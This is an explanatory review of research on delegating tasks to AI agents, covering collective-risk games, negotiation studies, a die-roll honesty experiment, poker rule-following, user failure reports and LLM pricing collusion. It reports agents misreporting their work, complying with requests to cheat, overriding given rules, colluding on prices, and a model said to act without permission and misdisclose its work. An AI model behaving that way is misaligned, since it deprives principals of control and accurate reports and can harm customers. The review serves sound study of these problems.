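The model's results match those of the 2022 experiment, in which delegating groups succeeded more often than direct players. But that experiment was small and the model's strategies came from it, so the match is weak support. The 2025 experiment is a more independent test, and its results are evidence against the model. Delegating groups did no better than direct players when there were three possible contributions, and much worse when there were five.

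The model's results for contributions don't match the experiment's either. When Terrucha and colleagues ran their model with four players, the range of error rates in which delegates contribute more became too small to see. In the experiment, delegates with three choices contributed significantly more than direct players. So small groups of delegates in the model contribute less than direct players and, at low error rates, succeed more often, while delegates in the experiment contributed as much or more and succeeded no more often.

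A single error rate can't explain both the delegates' failures and the direct players' success. In the model, direct play does better than delegation once the error rate passes about 0.16, but direct players would then make errors as often as principals do, and their groups would fail frequently. In the experiment, 91% of the direct groups with five choices reached the target. If four people who all mean to pay 2 never correct a shortfall, the calculation above gives that success rate only if they slip about once in 200 payments.

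If I were revising the model, I would drop the assumption of equal error rates first. Terrucha and colleagues defend it only as the simplest option in the absence of evidence.

Working out the right reply to a situation that hasn't happened yet is harder than pressing the intended button. If people slip in 1% of their payments but get 10% of their settings wrong, direct players have an 80% chance of success and self-programmed agents only 67%, according to the earlier table.

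The difference in risk also affects how much error fair players can tolerate. At a 90% risk, they can lose a good deal to errors and still earn more than selfish players. At 50%, paying nothing is as good for the group as reaching the target, so they have no such margin, and in the long run errors should push the model's population towards paying nothing, with or without agents. Most participants nevertheless seem to have aimed for the target. The lower risk is thus a good reason not to expect the model's numbers to carry over, but it doesn't explain why direct players did better. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), the preprint of the 2022 experiment, had already called for tests at lower levels of risk.

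Group size explains at most part of the conflict. In the model, both crossing points for success fall when groups are smaller, so delegation is better over a narrower range of error rates. This is consistent with four direct players having only forty payments in which to slip, instead of sixty. But delegation still does better at low error rates.

The model also describes what happens after much imitation, whereas the participants played two games. In the model, much of delegation's advantage comes from selfishness spreading more slowly, which is hard to observe in two games. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, list the link between short experiments and long-run dynamics as an open question for groups of people and machines.

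The most convincing explanation is the one Terrucha and colleagues give for the delegates' poor precision, which is that only direct players can adjust during the game. The model's direct players react to the previous round but never calculate the shortfall and make it up, a lack of self-correction that Terrucha and colleagues name as a limitation. If six direct players made up every shortfall before the last round, only their final six payments could still go wrong. At a 10% error rate, their chance of success would then rise from 58% to about 79%, compared with 67% for self-programmed agents.

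Even with this correction, direct players would trail ready-made agents, at 88%. The 2025 experiment cannot test that part of the model because all of its delegating participants had to configure their own agents.

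## Configuring an agent by goals, examples or written instructions

A one-sentence prompt can state a rule that the table in the 2025 collective-risk experiment could not express, such as "pay 2 units a round and make up any small shortfall at the end". But this sentence doesn't specify how large a "small" shortfall can be, or whether the agent should also cover for a partner who paid nothing. If the principal doesn't settle these questions, the agent's behaviour will depend on how the language model interprets the sentence.

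Tables and prompts therefore have opposite weaknesses. A table has a reply for every situation it distinguishes, but it distinguishes very few. A prompt can cover anything the principal thinks of, but the model has to fill in the rest. Goals and examples also leave gaps, since the agent has to choose the means to a goal and generalise from examples.

### Prompts as incomplete contracts

Economists know this problem from contracts between people. AEI's *Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract* describes a complete contract as one that specifies both parties' rights and duties in every possible future, which no real contract does. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), an experiment with agents that haggle over a used car, Imas, Lee and Misra treat the prompt as an incomplete contract. Principals can't give instructions for every contingency, and they write with a particular outcome in mind, so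 two people who want the same thing may write very different prompts.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that a developer can know the exact reward function, the formula a system was trained to maximise, and still be unsure what the system has learned to pursue. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) points out that the law of agency, which covers people who act for others, has also long dealt with under-specified instructions.

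However, a human broker with vague instructions can phone the client or follow the customs of the trade, while a software agent acting alone has only its prompt and its training. The user may not know the full prompt, because the companies that provide models often add hidden instructions to what the user writes.

Leaving out an instruction can have a large effect. Erlei and Meub (2026) found this in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, which simulated markets where sellers know better than their customers what the customers need, as in car repair or medicine. All the buyers and sellers were agents running on GPT-5.1. Some sellers had no stated objective, while others were told to be self-interested, to avoid inequality, or to care about the total gains of everyone in the market.

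The sellers without an objective behaved much like the self-interested ones and cheated customers when they could. Either of the two social objectives nearly eliminated cheating in one-off transactions. However, sellers with the objective of increasing total gains attracted customers with ruinously low prices, and in repeated markets, sellers with the objective of reducing inequality sold unnecessary expensive treatments to more customers. A business owner who forgot to mention honesty would therefore have had a dishonest agent, and asking for the greatest total benefit might have bankrupted the business.

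### The same car, the same goal and different prices

Imas and colleagues asked participants to write two "strategic playbooks", one for an agent buying a 2020 Toyota Camry and one for an agent selling it. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could buy one from a dealer for $22,000. Any price in between made both sides better off, so the agents were dividing a $4,000 surplus. If they failed to agree, neither side gained anything.

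Each participant's bonus was the average of what their two agents gained, divided by 1,000. Someone whose buyer paid $19,000 (a gain of $3,000) and whose seller got $20,500 (a gain of $2,500) earned a bonus of $2.75. The researchers showed participants examples of good and bad prompts and let them simulate negotiations as often as they liked before submitting. The agents then bargained with other participants' agents. For comparison, other people bargained with each other in real time under the same conditions.

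Prices were at least as dispersed between agents as between people, even though every agent was software with the same goal. eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by a company that sells simulated customers and benefits from this conclusion, reports a sample of 299 people who wrote prompts and 304 who bargained in person. It puts the variance 16.5% higher with agents, or a standard deviation only about 8% higher. This increase matters less than the finding that delegation didn't reduce the dispersion.

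Some of the variation is random, because a language model can produce different negotiations from identical prompts. To separate this randomness from the effect of the prompts, eLLMo matched each agent against many others and checked whether some people's agents consistently did better. It found that who wrote the two prompts accounted for about 73% of the variation in how the agents divided the surplus.

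In his slides on the study, Imas reports that participants' personal characteristics explained about 16.9% of the variation, while embeddings of the prompts explained 63%. An *embedding* represents a text as a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. The 63% is probably a rough figure, since embeddings often contain hundreds of numbers and can fit some random variation by chance. Still, the difference suggests that most of what made prompts better or worse had little to do with the traits the researchers measured.

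These traits sometimes had the opposite effect when people used agents instead of negotiating in person. eLLMo reports that women did worse than men when selling the car themselves, but the selling agents women configured did better than those men configured. The agents had no information about their users' gender, so the difference must have come from the prompts.

The effect on fairness is less clear. Imas's slides show a peak at the even split, and Erlei and Meub cite these fair splits as evidence that agents reproduce social norms. But eLLMo reports that even splits fell from about 35% of deals between people to 14% between agents, and concludes that delegation weakens the norms. The findings are compatible, since a peak can remain visible after shrinking by more than half.

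### Why the shared goal matters

In an ordinary market, different prices are weak evidence that anyone made a mistake, because a person who sells a car for $19,000 while another holds out for $21,000 may have wanted a quick sale. The experiment largely rules out such differences in preference by giving everyone the same information and the same financial goal. If everyone had written the best possible prompt, their agents would have done equally well apart from chance. Some people's agents consistently did better, so many people must have written prompts that served the goal less well than they could have.

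Some of the dispersion may still reflect people's tastes, because paying people for the same thing doesn't guarantee that they want the same thing. A $1,000 difference in the price of the car changed a participant's bonus by only 50 cents. Some participants may have given that up because they preferred a fair deal or wanted to finish the task sooner. Imas and colleagues list effort among the differences between people that could affect the results.

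The method also can't detect a mistake that everyone makes. If all participants had forgotten to say when the agent should walk away, all the agents would have had the same gap in their instructions, and the prices might have been quite uniform. Dispersion shows that some people instructed their agents better than others, but not how closely even the best-instructed agents did what people wanted.

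### Machine fluency and specification hazard

Imas and colleagues use the term *machine fluency* for the ability to instruct an AI agent to pursue one's own objective. They found that it varied considerably and that people's characteristics partly predicted it. They see it as a possible new source of economic inequality, since people with the same goal and the same software can get very different results.

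So far, "machine fluency" mostly names whatever made some prompts work better than others. To show that it is a general skill, researchers would have to test whether people who instruct one agent well also instruct another well. eLLMo's summary reports that participants instructed their buying agents more effectively than their selling agents, which is some reason to doubt that the skill is general.

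A competition run by researchers at MIT in February 2025 put more weight on generalisation. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes it as inspired by Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the 1980s, in which people submitted computer programs to play a game of cooperation. Contestants in the MIT competition submitted prompts instead. According to MIT Sloan, they first refined their prompts in practice negotiations over a used lamp, then tested them in an unfamiliar negotiation. In the tournament, their agents bargained over a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job, so advice specific to lamps would have been little help.

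Warmth helped the agents reach deals, as it might help a person. But MIT Sloan (2026) argues that agents should do far better when they combine established principles of human negotiation with technical strategies specific to AI than when they rely on either alone. If so, a principal who explains the task as they would to a human broker may be at a disadvantage against someone who knows how language models respond to particular wording.

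*Specification hazard*, the other term that Imas and colleagues introduce, is the danger that an agent will pursue something other than what its principal wants because its instructions are incomplete. The name alludes to *moral hazard*, the economist's term for problems such as employees working less when nobody is watching. An employer can respond to moral hazard by paying a commission, but paying a language model more will not make it try harder, so its principal has to rely on the wording of the instructions. For example, eLLMo suggests that an agent told to "get the best deal possible" might avoid conflict or close the deal as quickly as possible.

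It can be hard to say what kind of error this is. Suppose a seller wants at least $20,000 for the car but writes only "get a good price", and the agent accepts $19,000. This is a configuration error rather than an execution error, because the agent followed its instructions but the seller, who had a definite minimum in mind, left it out of them. If the seller never thought about a minimum, the agent violated no intention, and the model's default behaviour determined the lowest acceptable price.

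Models also sometimes fail to follow a limit they were given, which is a different problem from a missing limit. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives the example of a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone.

### Better models or better instructions

Imas reports in slides that using better models made "not much of a difference" to the results of the car experiment. Other experiments suggest that the choice of model matters a lot. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), language models bargained over the prices of real consumer products. Stanford HAI reports that in such retail negotiations, buyers with weaker agents tended to pay around 2% more than when both agents were equally capable.

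Anthropic tested the same question in Project Deal, a market among its employees. It ran four versions of the market at once, and only one led to real exchanges. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants did not know about this difference.

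For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are sizeable given the median price of $12. In one case, a person's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when a Haiku agent sold it and $65 when an Opus agent did, though the principals had given the same instructions both times.

Asking for a particular bargaining style, however, had no clear effect. Anthropic compared participants who had asked their agents to bargain aggressively with those who hadn't. The aggressive agents were not significantly more likely to sell an item and did not pay less when buying. When they sold something, they got about $6 more, but almost all of this difference disappeared once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices.

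But an asking price is also an instruction, and it may well matter more than the agent's haggling tone, although people who set higher asking prices may also have owned better things. The experiment is good evidence that telling an agent to be tough achieves little, but it doesn't show that prompts in general make little difference.

Anthropic acknowledges a tension between its results and those of Imas and colleagues. The way people configured their agents could explain much of it. In Project Deal, the prompts came from interviews that lasted less than ten minutes and probably evened out differences in skill, whereas participants in the car experiment had to write complete playbooks themselves.

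The findings about models may also be compatible. A strong model has an advantage over a weak one, but if everyone switches to the strong model, it gives no one an advantage, and the differences between their prompts remain. In a real market, two companies' agents might use different models and have instructions of very different quality, and then both effects would matter.

### What the employees noticed

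People with weaker agents did not seem to realise they had got worse deals. On a scale of 1 to 7, where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Their satisfaction with individual deals didn't differ significantly either.

This is not very surprising, because someone who sells a broken bike for $38 may consider the price fair without knowing that another agent could have sold it for $65. Participants also ranked the results of all four markets, which they could see side by side, and these rankings are more revealing. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result.

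Anthropic concludes that participants didn't notice their disadvantage, but this comparison is too small to show much. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant. A modest majority might notice the disadvantage in a larger group. The participants also worked for the company that made the agents, and may have judged them kindly.

Some failures were easier to spot. One employee's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. Anthropic found it "a bit uncanny" that Claude had guessed his taste so accurately, but acknowledged that a person probably wouldn't have bought the same board twice. The employee's instructions were an incomplete contract, because few people would think to tell a shopping assistant not to buy things they already have.

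### Rules, examples and goals in a test of honesty

In these markets, all the principals used written instructions. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared several forms of configuration. Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who always reported a 6 earned 60. Nobody else's choices affected the result, so this was not a strategic decision, but that makes it easier to isolate the effect of the configuration.

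Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others gave an agent rules by entering the number it should report for each of the six possible rolls. A third group trained an agent by choosing one of three sets of examples, in which the reports were honest, sometimes too high or always 6. The rest set a goal on a seven-position dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The further they turned it towards profit, the higher the agent's target total, and the agent raised randomly chosen reports until the reports added up to that total.

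The proportion of honest participants fell as the configuration became less explicit. The last column of the table, a calculation not in the paper, gives the chance that someone who chose every setting at random would count as honest.

| Who reported the rolls | Honest participants | Honest by random choice |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 95% | – |
| An agent with explicit rules | about 75% | about 0.002% |
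| An agent trained on examples | about 50% | 33% |
| An agent with a goal | about 15% | 14% |

The figures come from an experiment with 597 participants in which those assigned an agent had to use it. The figures were almost the same in a second experiment, with 801 participants, in which people could choose whether to delegate.

### Whether vague configuration hides intentions or blurs them

Köbis and colleagues argue that vague configuration lets people cheat without having to tell the machine how. Someone who writes a rule to report every 1 as a 6 has to recognise that they are asking for a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell themselves that the machine worked out the rest. On this view, participants know what they want, and the interface helps them hide it, perhaps even from themselves.

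The alternative explanation is that vague interfaces lead some people to request more cheating than they intend. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so a confused participant could err only toward cheating. "Maximize profit" also sounds like a respectable goal, and people may have assumed that any option the researchers offered was acceptable.

At least some participants knew what they were asking for. The 15% honesty rate alone doesn't show this, because random settings would have produced almost the same rate. However, people who set the dial at random would rarely choose full profit, whereas the odds of full rather than partial cheating rose significantly in the two vaguer conditions taken together. In a separate check of the examples, the most common expectation about how each trained agent would behave was also correct.

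Other results fit less well with the idea that people use vagueness to hide dishonesty. The researchers had predicted that more people would delegate when the configuration was vague, but about half delegated with each interface. Participants' answers about guilt, responsibility and fear of punishment showed no clear pattern. Even explicit rules reduced honesty by 20 percentage points, an effect that the researchers had not expected and that vagueness can't explain.

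Vague interfaces probably both make deliberate cheating more comfortable and turn indifference or confusion into requests that look dishonest. Telling these two effects apart would require a record of what people wanted before they saw the interface.

Köbis and colleagues came closer to this in an experiment that asked 390 people to write instructions for a human agent and for a language model, then to state what they expected the agent to report for each roll. The researchers classified about 25% of the instructions as asking for cheating, about the same as with explicit rules. So giving people the freedom to be vague in their own words produced much less dishonesty than giving them a dial.

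Other people who read the same instructions classified 40% as requests to cheat, so writers and readers must have disagreed about at least 15% of the texts. Some writers may have been reluctant to admit what they wanted, and some readers may have seen dishonesty where none was meant. Either way, a principal's written instructions can be ambiguous even for a task as simple as reporting a number.

The agents' behaviour was also much noisier when principals wanted a little cheating than when they wanted complete honesty. The researchers found a similar pattern in a version of the experiment where participants declared income for tax. Both human and machine agents declared the full income in roughly six out of ten cases when the principal wanted partial cheating. An instruction to cheat moderately leaves more to interpret than an instruction to be completely honest, because the agent has to decide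 how much to cheat.

When principals asked for full cheating, human agents often refused even though it cost them money, whereas the language models complied with 79% to 98% of such requests in the die-roll task. A principal who delegates to a person thus gets some protection against their own worst instructions, but with the models in this experiment, someone had to add that protection explicitly. A general reminder about fairness was usually not enough, and the most effective addition was a flat prohibition on misreporting at the end of the principal's prompt. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are now old, and newer models may behave differently.

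### When the goal is already clear

Leaving the details to a model can work very well if the goal needs no interpretation. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people bargained in groups of three over coloured chips. Each player knew what every colour was worth to them, but not to the others. They took turns proposing trades, and after nine turns they kept whatever value they had gained. The players did not have to write a prompt, because the researchers had already designed the agent and the game defined the objective.

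Every participant played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. An *advisor* suggested a move before the player decided, a *coach* commented on the move the player proposed, and a *delegate* made the move for the player. On each turn, players could also ignore the AI and play for themselves.

Participants preferred the advisor. 44% chose it as their favourite, while 19% chose the delegate. But groups gained significantly more in total only when they had access to the delegate. Although the model's proposals were better than people's in all three conditions, players with an advisor or a coach often changed or ignored them, usually in favour of more cautious trades that fitted social norms. Zhu and colleagues call this the *human filter*.

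Since not everyone used the delegate when it was available, the average gain across all players with access understates the gain for those who used it. Adjusting for this makes the estimated individual gain about 1.5 times as large, although the researchers call this result only suggestive. The delegates also made proposals that benefited other players, and raised the gains of players who weren't using the AI by 21.6%.

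These results are a good argument for delegation when the goal is fixed and the model plays better than its user. They are less useful when the goal is unclear. A player who rejects a profitable trade because it seems unfair loses money in this game, but may be expressing a preference that the researchers' scoring leaves out. In that case, a player who filters the agent's advice would be correcting its objective, even if they seem to be ignoring good advice.

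## How language-model agents depart from the strategy they are given

A delegate that runs on a table of rules looks up the entry for the current situation and pays that amount, without interpreting anything. A language model has to work out each move from its prompt, and it can go wrong even if the prompt is an exact description of what the principal wants.

Suppose a principal in the four-player collective-risk dilemma writes "pay 2 units a round and make up any small shortfall at the end". The group needs 80 units, and the account holds 70 before the last round. The agent first has to recognise that the account holds 70 units with one round left. It then has to predict what its partners will do, which is probably to pay 2 each, as before. From this it should conclude that the account will reach 76 without its own payment, so it needs to pay 4. Finally, it has to act on that conclusion.

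The agent might miscount the rounds, expect a partner to cover the gap, get the sum wrong, or conclude that it should pay 4 but pay 2 anyway. In all four cases, the principal sees a payment of 2 and an account that ends at 78. Some recent experiments make it possible to tell such failures apart.

### A poker hand, step by step

In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), Wang tested whether language-model agents make the moves they announce, and whether the announced moves follow from their reasoning. The agents played Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which players bet on partly hidden cards. Poker is useful here because software can estimate a hand's chance of winning and derive a reference move for every decision.

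In Wang's tests, the agents' moves almost always matched their stated decisions. Wang ran 200 hands each with Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. When the agents wrote their decision on a separate line, their move contradicted it in 0.7% of cases for Haiku, 1.8% for Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. The DeepSeek-Reasoner figure covers only the 62% of its responses that contained such a line.

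A cruder method, which searched the agents' free text for phrases like "should raise", put the mismatch at 26% for Haiku and 22% for Flash-Lite. Agents often mention several options before choosing one, and the search picked out the wrong option. Keyword searches used to audit an agent's written reasoning could produce the same kind of false alarm.

To answer the second question, Wang had Haiku play another 150 hands and write down four things before each move: its chance of winning (the *equity*), the *pot odds*, the rule it was following, and its decision. The pot odds are the cost of *calling*, or paying to stay in the hand, divided by the size of the pot after the call. If the pot holds 50 chips and calling costs 10, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167, and calling is profitable on average if the equity is higher than that.

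The agent's instructions were to fold if its equity was below the pot odds, raise if its equity exceeded them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. In one hand, the agent estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, and it restated the rule correctly. The rule required a raise because the difference was 0.253, but the agent decided to call, explaining that its hand had only "marginal strength" against several opponents. It then called, so comparing only its announced decision with its move would not have revealed the error.

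Haiku chose the reference move in 62.1% of 1,928 decisions. Wang could classify 653 of the errors:

| Source of the error | Share of Haiku's classified errors |
|---|---|
| The estimated equity was off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% |
| The estimates were plausible, but the decision contradicted the rule | 33.4% |
| The decision was close to a threshold | 28.8% |

Wang places the gap between reasoning and action almost entirely in the step from reasoning to conclusion, which is right if that step is compared only with the final move. Haiku contradicted its own stated rule in 11.3% of decisions, about sixteen times as often as it contradicted its announced decision. But the largest group of errors arose earlier, when the agent misjudged its chances. DeepSeek-Reasoner contradicted the rule in only 3.1% of decisions, and about half of its classified errors came from bad estimates.

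Haiku broke the rule 218 times, and in 217 of those cases it was too cautious, replacing a raise with something more passive. Wang argues that an agent that simply couldn't compare two numbers would err in both directions, so hedging must have overridden the arithmetic.

However, the rule strongly favours raising. When nobody has bet, staying in costs nothing, so the pot odds are zero and the rule, taken literally, requires a raise with any hand that has more than a 5% chance of winning. An agent that should raise can only err by being too passive. Few good players would raise that often, and some of Haiku's violations may have been better poker than the rule. That would suit a principal who mainly wants to win, but a principal who wants the rule followed has an agent that replaces it with its own judgement about one time in nine.

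Wang cut violations from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions with firmer wording, which told some agents to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats. Putting a rule in the prompt without making the agent write out its steps did little. Haiku chose the reference move 54.6% of the time with such a rule and 53.1% without it, while Flash-Lite did worse with the rule. This comparison of agents with and without the rule is weak because that version of the rule left the choice between calling and raising open, so an agent could obey it and still miss the reference move.

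### Beliefs that agents don't act on

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, used three games to look more closely at how LLM agents turn observations into beliefs and beliefs into actions. In the simplest, the agent repeatedly chooses between actions A and B against an opponent whose habits it has to infer. The second is simplified poker with three players and 20 cards. The third, The Chameleon, is a party game in which one player doesn't know the secret word and tries to hide that ignorance.

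The main experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, because researchers can inspect the internal states of these models. Sobotka and colleagues trained *linear probes*, simple statistical models that predict a hidden fact (such as the opponent's strategy) from the language model's internal activity. They call a probe's prediction the model's internal belief. They also asked each model to state its belief in words.

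The models' internal beliefs were more accurate than their stated ones in four of five tasks. The exception was guessing the secret word, where the researchers had to use a weaker kind of probe. So when a principal asks an agent what it expects the other players to do, the answer may be less accurate than the model's internal beliefs.

The models' beliefs also became less reliable as the games went on. By the tenth round of the two-action game, their internal belief updates matched ideal updates less than half as well as at the start, and Llama reacted too weakly to new evidence. The collective-risk dilemma lasts ten rounds, and an agent playing it may need to notice that a partner has stopped contributing.

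Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, similarly found that the contributions of Qwen 2.5 agents stayed flat or rose over a ten-round public-goods game, whereas people's usually decline. The agents also didn't react to the last round. The paper is a working draft, and the models it covers are fairly old and small. In the experiment by Huynh and colleagues, the newer Qwen3-235B usually stopped paying in the last round.

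The gap between belief and action was larger. Sobotka and colleagues found that, in about 95% of the two-action games, the best reply to the model's internal belief had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play.

This figure sounds worse than it is because it counts every gain, however small. Even a model that chose the better action 99% of the time would fall slightly short of the best reply. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama's play covered 34.4% of the distance between random and perfect play. Acting on its own internal beliefs would have covered about 97.5%, as calculated from the paper's figures.

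One trivial cause was the letter used to name each action. When the better action was called A, Llama often chose it with a probability above 0.9, but when it was called B, the probability was much lower. The preference for A remained even when the researchers listed B first. In the paper's sample prompt, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points, depending on the opponent, and A earns 4.2 or 4.4, so choosing A earns at least 3.5 fewer points per round. Few principals would think of action names as part of the configuration.

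Writing the internal beliefs into the prompt changed the models' choices considerably and reduced the letter bias, but didn't consistently improve their payoffs. A principal therefore can't count on fixing the problem by telling the agent what its opponent is like.

### Which gaps narrow in newer models

Sobotka and colleagues repeated some of the tests on GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, leaving out those that require access to a model's internal states. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned in a scratchpad before answering, which made their stated beliefs more accurate in almost all tasks and mostly removed the letter bias. Their belief updates still deteriorated over time, though more slowly. GPT-5.4 mini, which had no scratchpad, still had a letter bias, but in favour of B.

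In the two-action games, GPT-5.4 mini usually chose the best reply to its own stated belief. Switching to that reply would have raised its expected payoff in only 8.5% of trials. When the researchers added a third action, that share rose to 28.1%.

A likely reason is that small games often don't require a belief about the opponent. In half of all two-action games with random payoffs, one action is better whatever the opponent does, as B is in the sample prompt. When both players have three actions, this happens in only one game in nine. A model can therefore do well in small games without using its belief about the opponent, and the weakness shows up in larger ones. Sobotka and colleagues report the three-action test only for GPT-5.4 mini, so it is unclear whether the gap would also reopen for models that reason in a scratchpad. Most real negotiations offer far more than three actions. For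 example, an agent selling a used car can ask for any price.

### What users report

Departures are easy to measure in games because researchers know what the agent should have done. In everyday use, often only the user knows this. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities where people discuss AI agents. Using GPT-5.1, they identified 4,367 posts about agents that had carried out a task in a way the user didn't expect. These posts described 6,623 failures.

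In 13.0% of these failures, the agent violated an explicit instruction. In another 11.5%, it departed from the expected course of the work, often a plan that the user had approved. In a further 10.3%, it misreported what it had done. One user, for example, found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting otherwise. Wang's finding that agents do what they announce is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because an agent can reliably state its next move and still misreport it afterwards.

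These percentages are shares of reported failures, so they can't show how often agents fail. People are more likely to post about striking failures and can't post about ones they never noticed. Nearly three quarters of the posts about failures came from three communities that focus on programming, which usually doesn't involve strategic decisions.

Mittal and colleagues use the Reddit posts only to identify what kinds of failure occur. They also asked 73 experienced users which kinds they had encountered, and the ranking from this survey had almost no correlation with the ranking from Reddit. The survey is a rough guide too, because only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure.

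Self-selected reports are good evidence that a kind of failure happens and that users mind it, but much weaker evidence of who was at fault. A user who complains that an agent ignored an instruction may have written an ambiguous one, and researchers who see only the complaint can't tell.

Over the 18 months, the group of failures that includes violated instructions and abandoned plans fell from 31% to 21% of the total. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions. That may be true, but the share of complaints about other problems, such as agents that keep running without making progress, grew over the same period. The first group's share could therefore have fallen even if the number of complaints about it stayed the same. If people posted 31 complaints about these failures every month while the monthly total rose from 100 to 150, the share would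 also fall from 31% to 21%.

### Prices that no principal asked for

An agent can also follow every instruction and still do something its principal never requested. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language-model agents set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. After each period, each agent received all the prices and the quantity it had sold. It couldn't communicate with its competitor and had no information that the competitor was also software.

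Each agent received a prompt to maximise its firm's long-term profit, with no mention of collusion, retaliation or price wars. Two such agents still quickly reached prices well above the competitive level, the price firms would charge if they competed only once and each chose its best reply to the other.

Small changes in the wording of a prompt made a large difference to how agents set prices. Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that differed only in the last few lines of the opening paragraph, where one repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit and the other mentioned that lowering the price could increase sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first produced higher prices, and profits close to what a monopolist would have earned. A shop owner could easily write either sentence without expecting it to affect how hard the agent competes.

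High prices can be stable when undercutting a competitor provokes retaliation. Suppose two shops each earn $50 a week at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $70 that week, but the competitor then matches the lower price and both earn $40 a week from then on. The first shop gains $20 once and loses $10 every week afterwards, so two weeks of low prices erase the gain. An agent that cares about long-term profit and expects retaliation will keep its price high.

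The agents tended to answer low prices with low prices for several periods, then gradually raised them again. In their written reasoning, they often warned against price wars, especially under the prompt that led to higher prices. To test whether this reasoning affected the prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's reasoning with text from another session that advised avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The text an agent writes before acting can therefore influence what it does, but it may not contain all the reasons for the agent's choice.

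These prices are better described as an unforeseen interaction than as an execution error. The agents were told to pursue profit and did so successfully, but the high prices depended on how each agent responded to the other. The firms may welcome the result at their customers' expense, but they could also face legal trouble. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

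Earlier pricing software could also learn to keep prices high, but only after long and costly training. Language models need no such training, which makes the problem more likely to arise in practice. Fish and colleagues obtained similar results when they varied demand, had different kinds of pricing agents compete, or replaced the original model with GPT-5.2, and they found similar behaviour in auctions. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) builds on this work and uses the term *autonomous algorithmic collusion* for high prices that AI systems produce without being designed to collude. The evidence still comes from simulated markets, and the main experiment had only two competitors.

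### The strongest models

The newer models in the experiment by Sobotka and colleagues were better at forming beliefs and acting on them, but greater ability doesn't guarantee that an agent will stay within its instructions. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it told users about its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

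According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes carried on with a task in tests without asking for permission, used external tools when it was unsafe to do so, and failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done. The UK AI Security Institute had already found that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

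These press reports give no failure rates for GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI ran the tests itself, so we cannot tell how often the model overstepped its limits or compare it with the models in the poker study. But OpenAI's decision not to release the model is good evidence that the problem was serious, because the company had a strong commercial reason to release it.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at respecting users' limits. It was also less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", stopping before a task is finished. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

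When told to buy a car for at most $20,000, a lazy agent might give up after the seller rejects its first offer of $18,500, while an overly persistent one might pay $20,500 to close the deal.

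## Whether people can predict what a configured agent will do

If a principal knew beforehand that an agent would pay $20,500 for a car despite a $20,000 limit, they could reword the prompt or choose a different agent. The principal can try to predict this by reading the configuration, generalising from the agent's past behaviour, or asking the agent. Researchers have found serious problems with all three methods, but they have rarely tested whether people can predict the behaviour of agents that those people configured themselves.

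### Reading the rules

Explicit rules should be the easiest kind of configuration to predict from, because a computer follows them exactly. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people could make such predictions from rules written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what a robot must do and when. They showed 62 people a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which a blue agent had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into red players. Participants saw a starting position and the blue agent's rules, then judged whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some would lose, or no plan could obey the rules. Each participant judged 30 cases and earned $0.67 for every correct answer.

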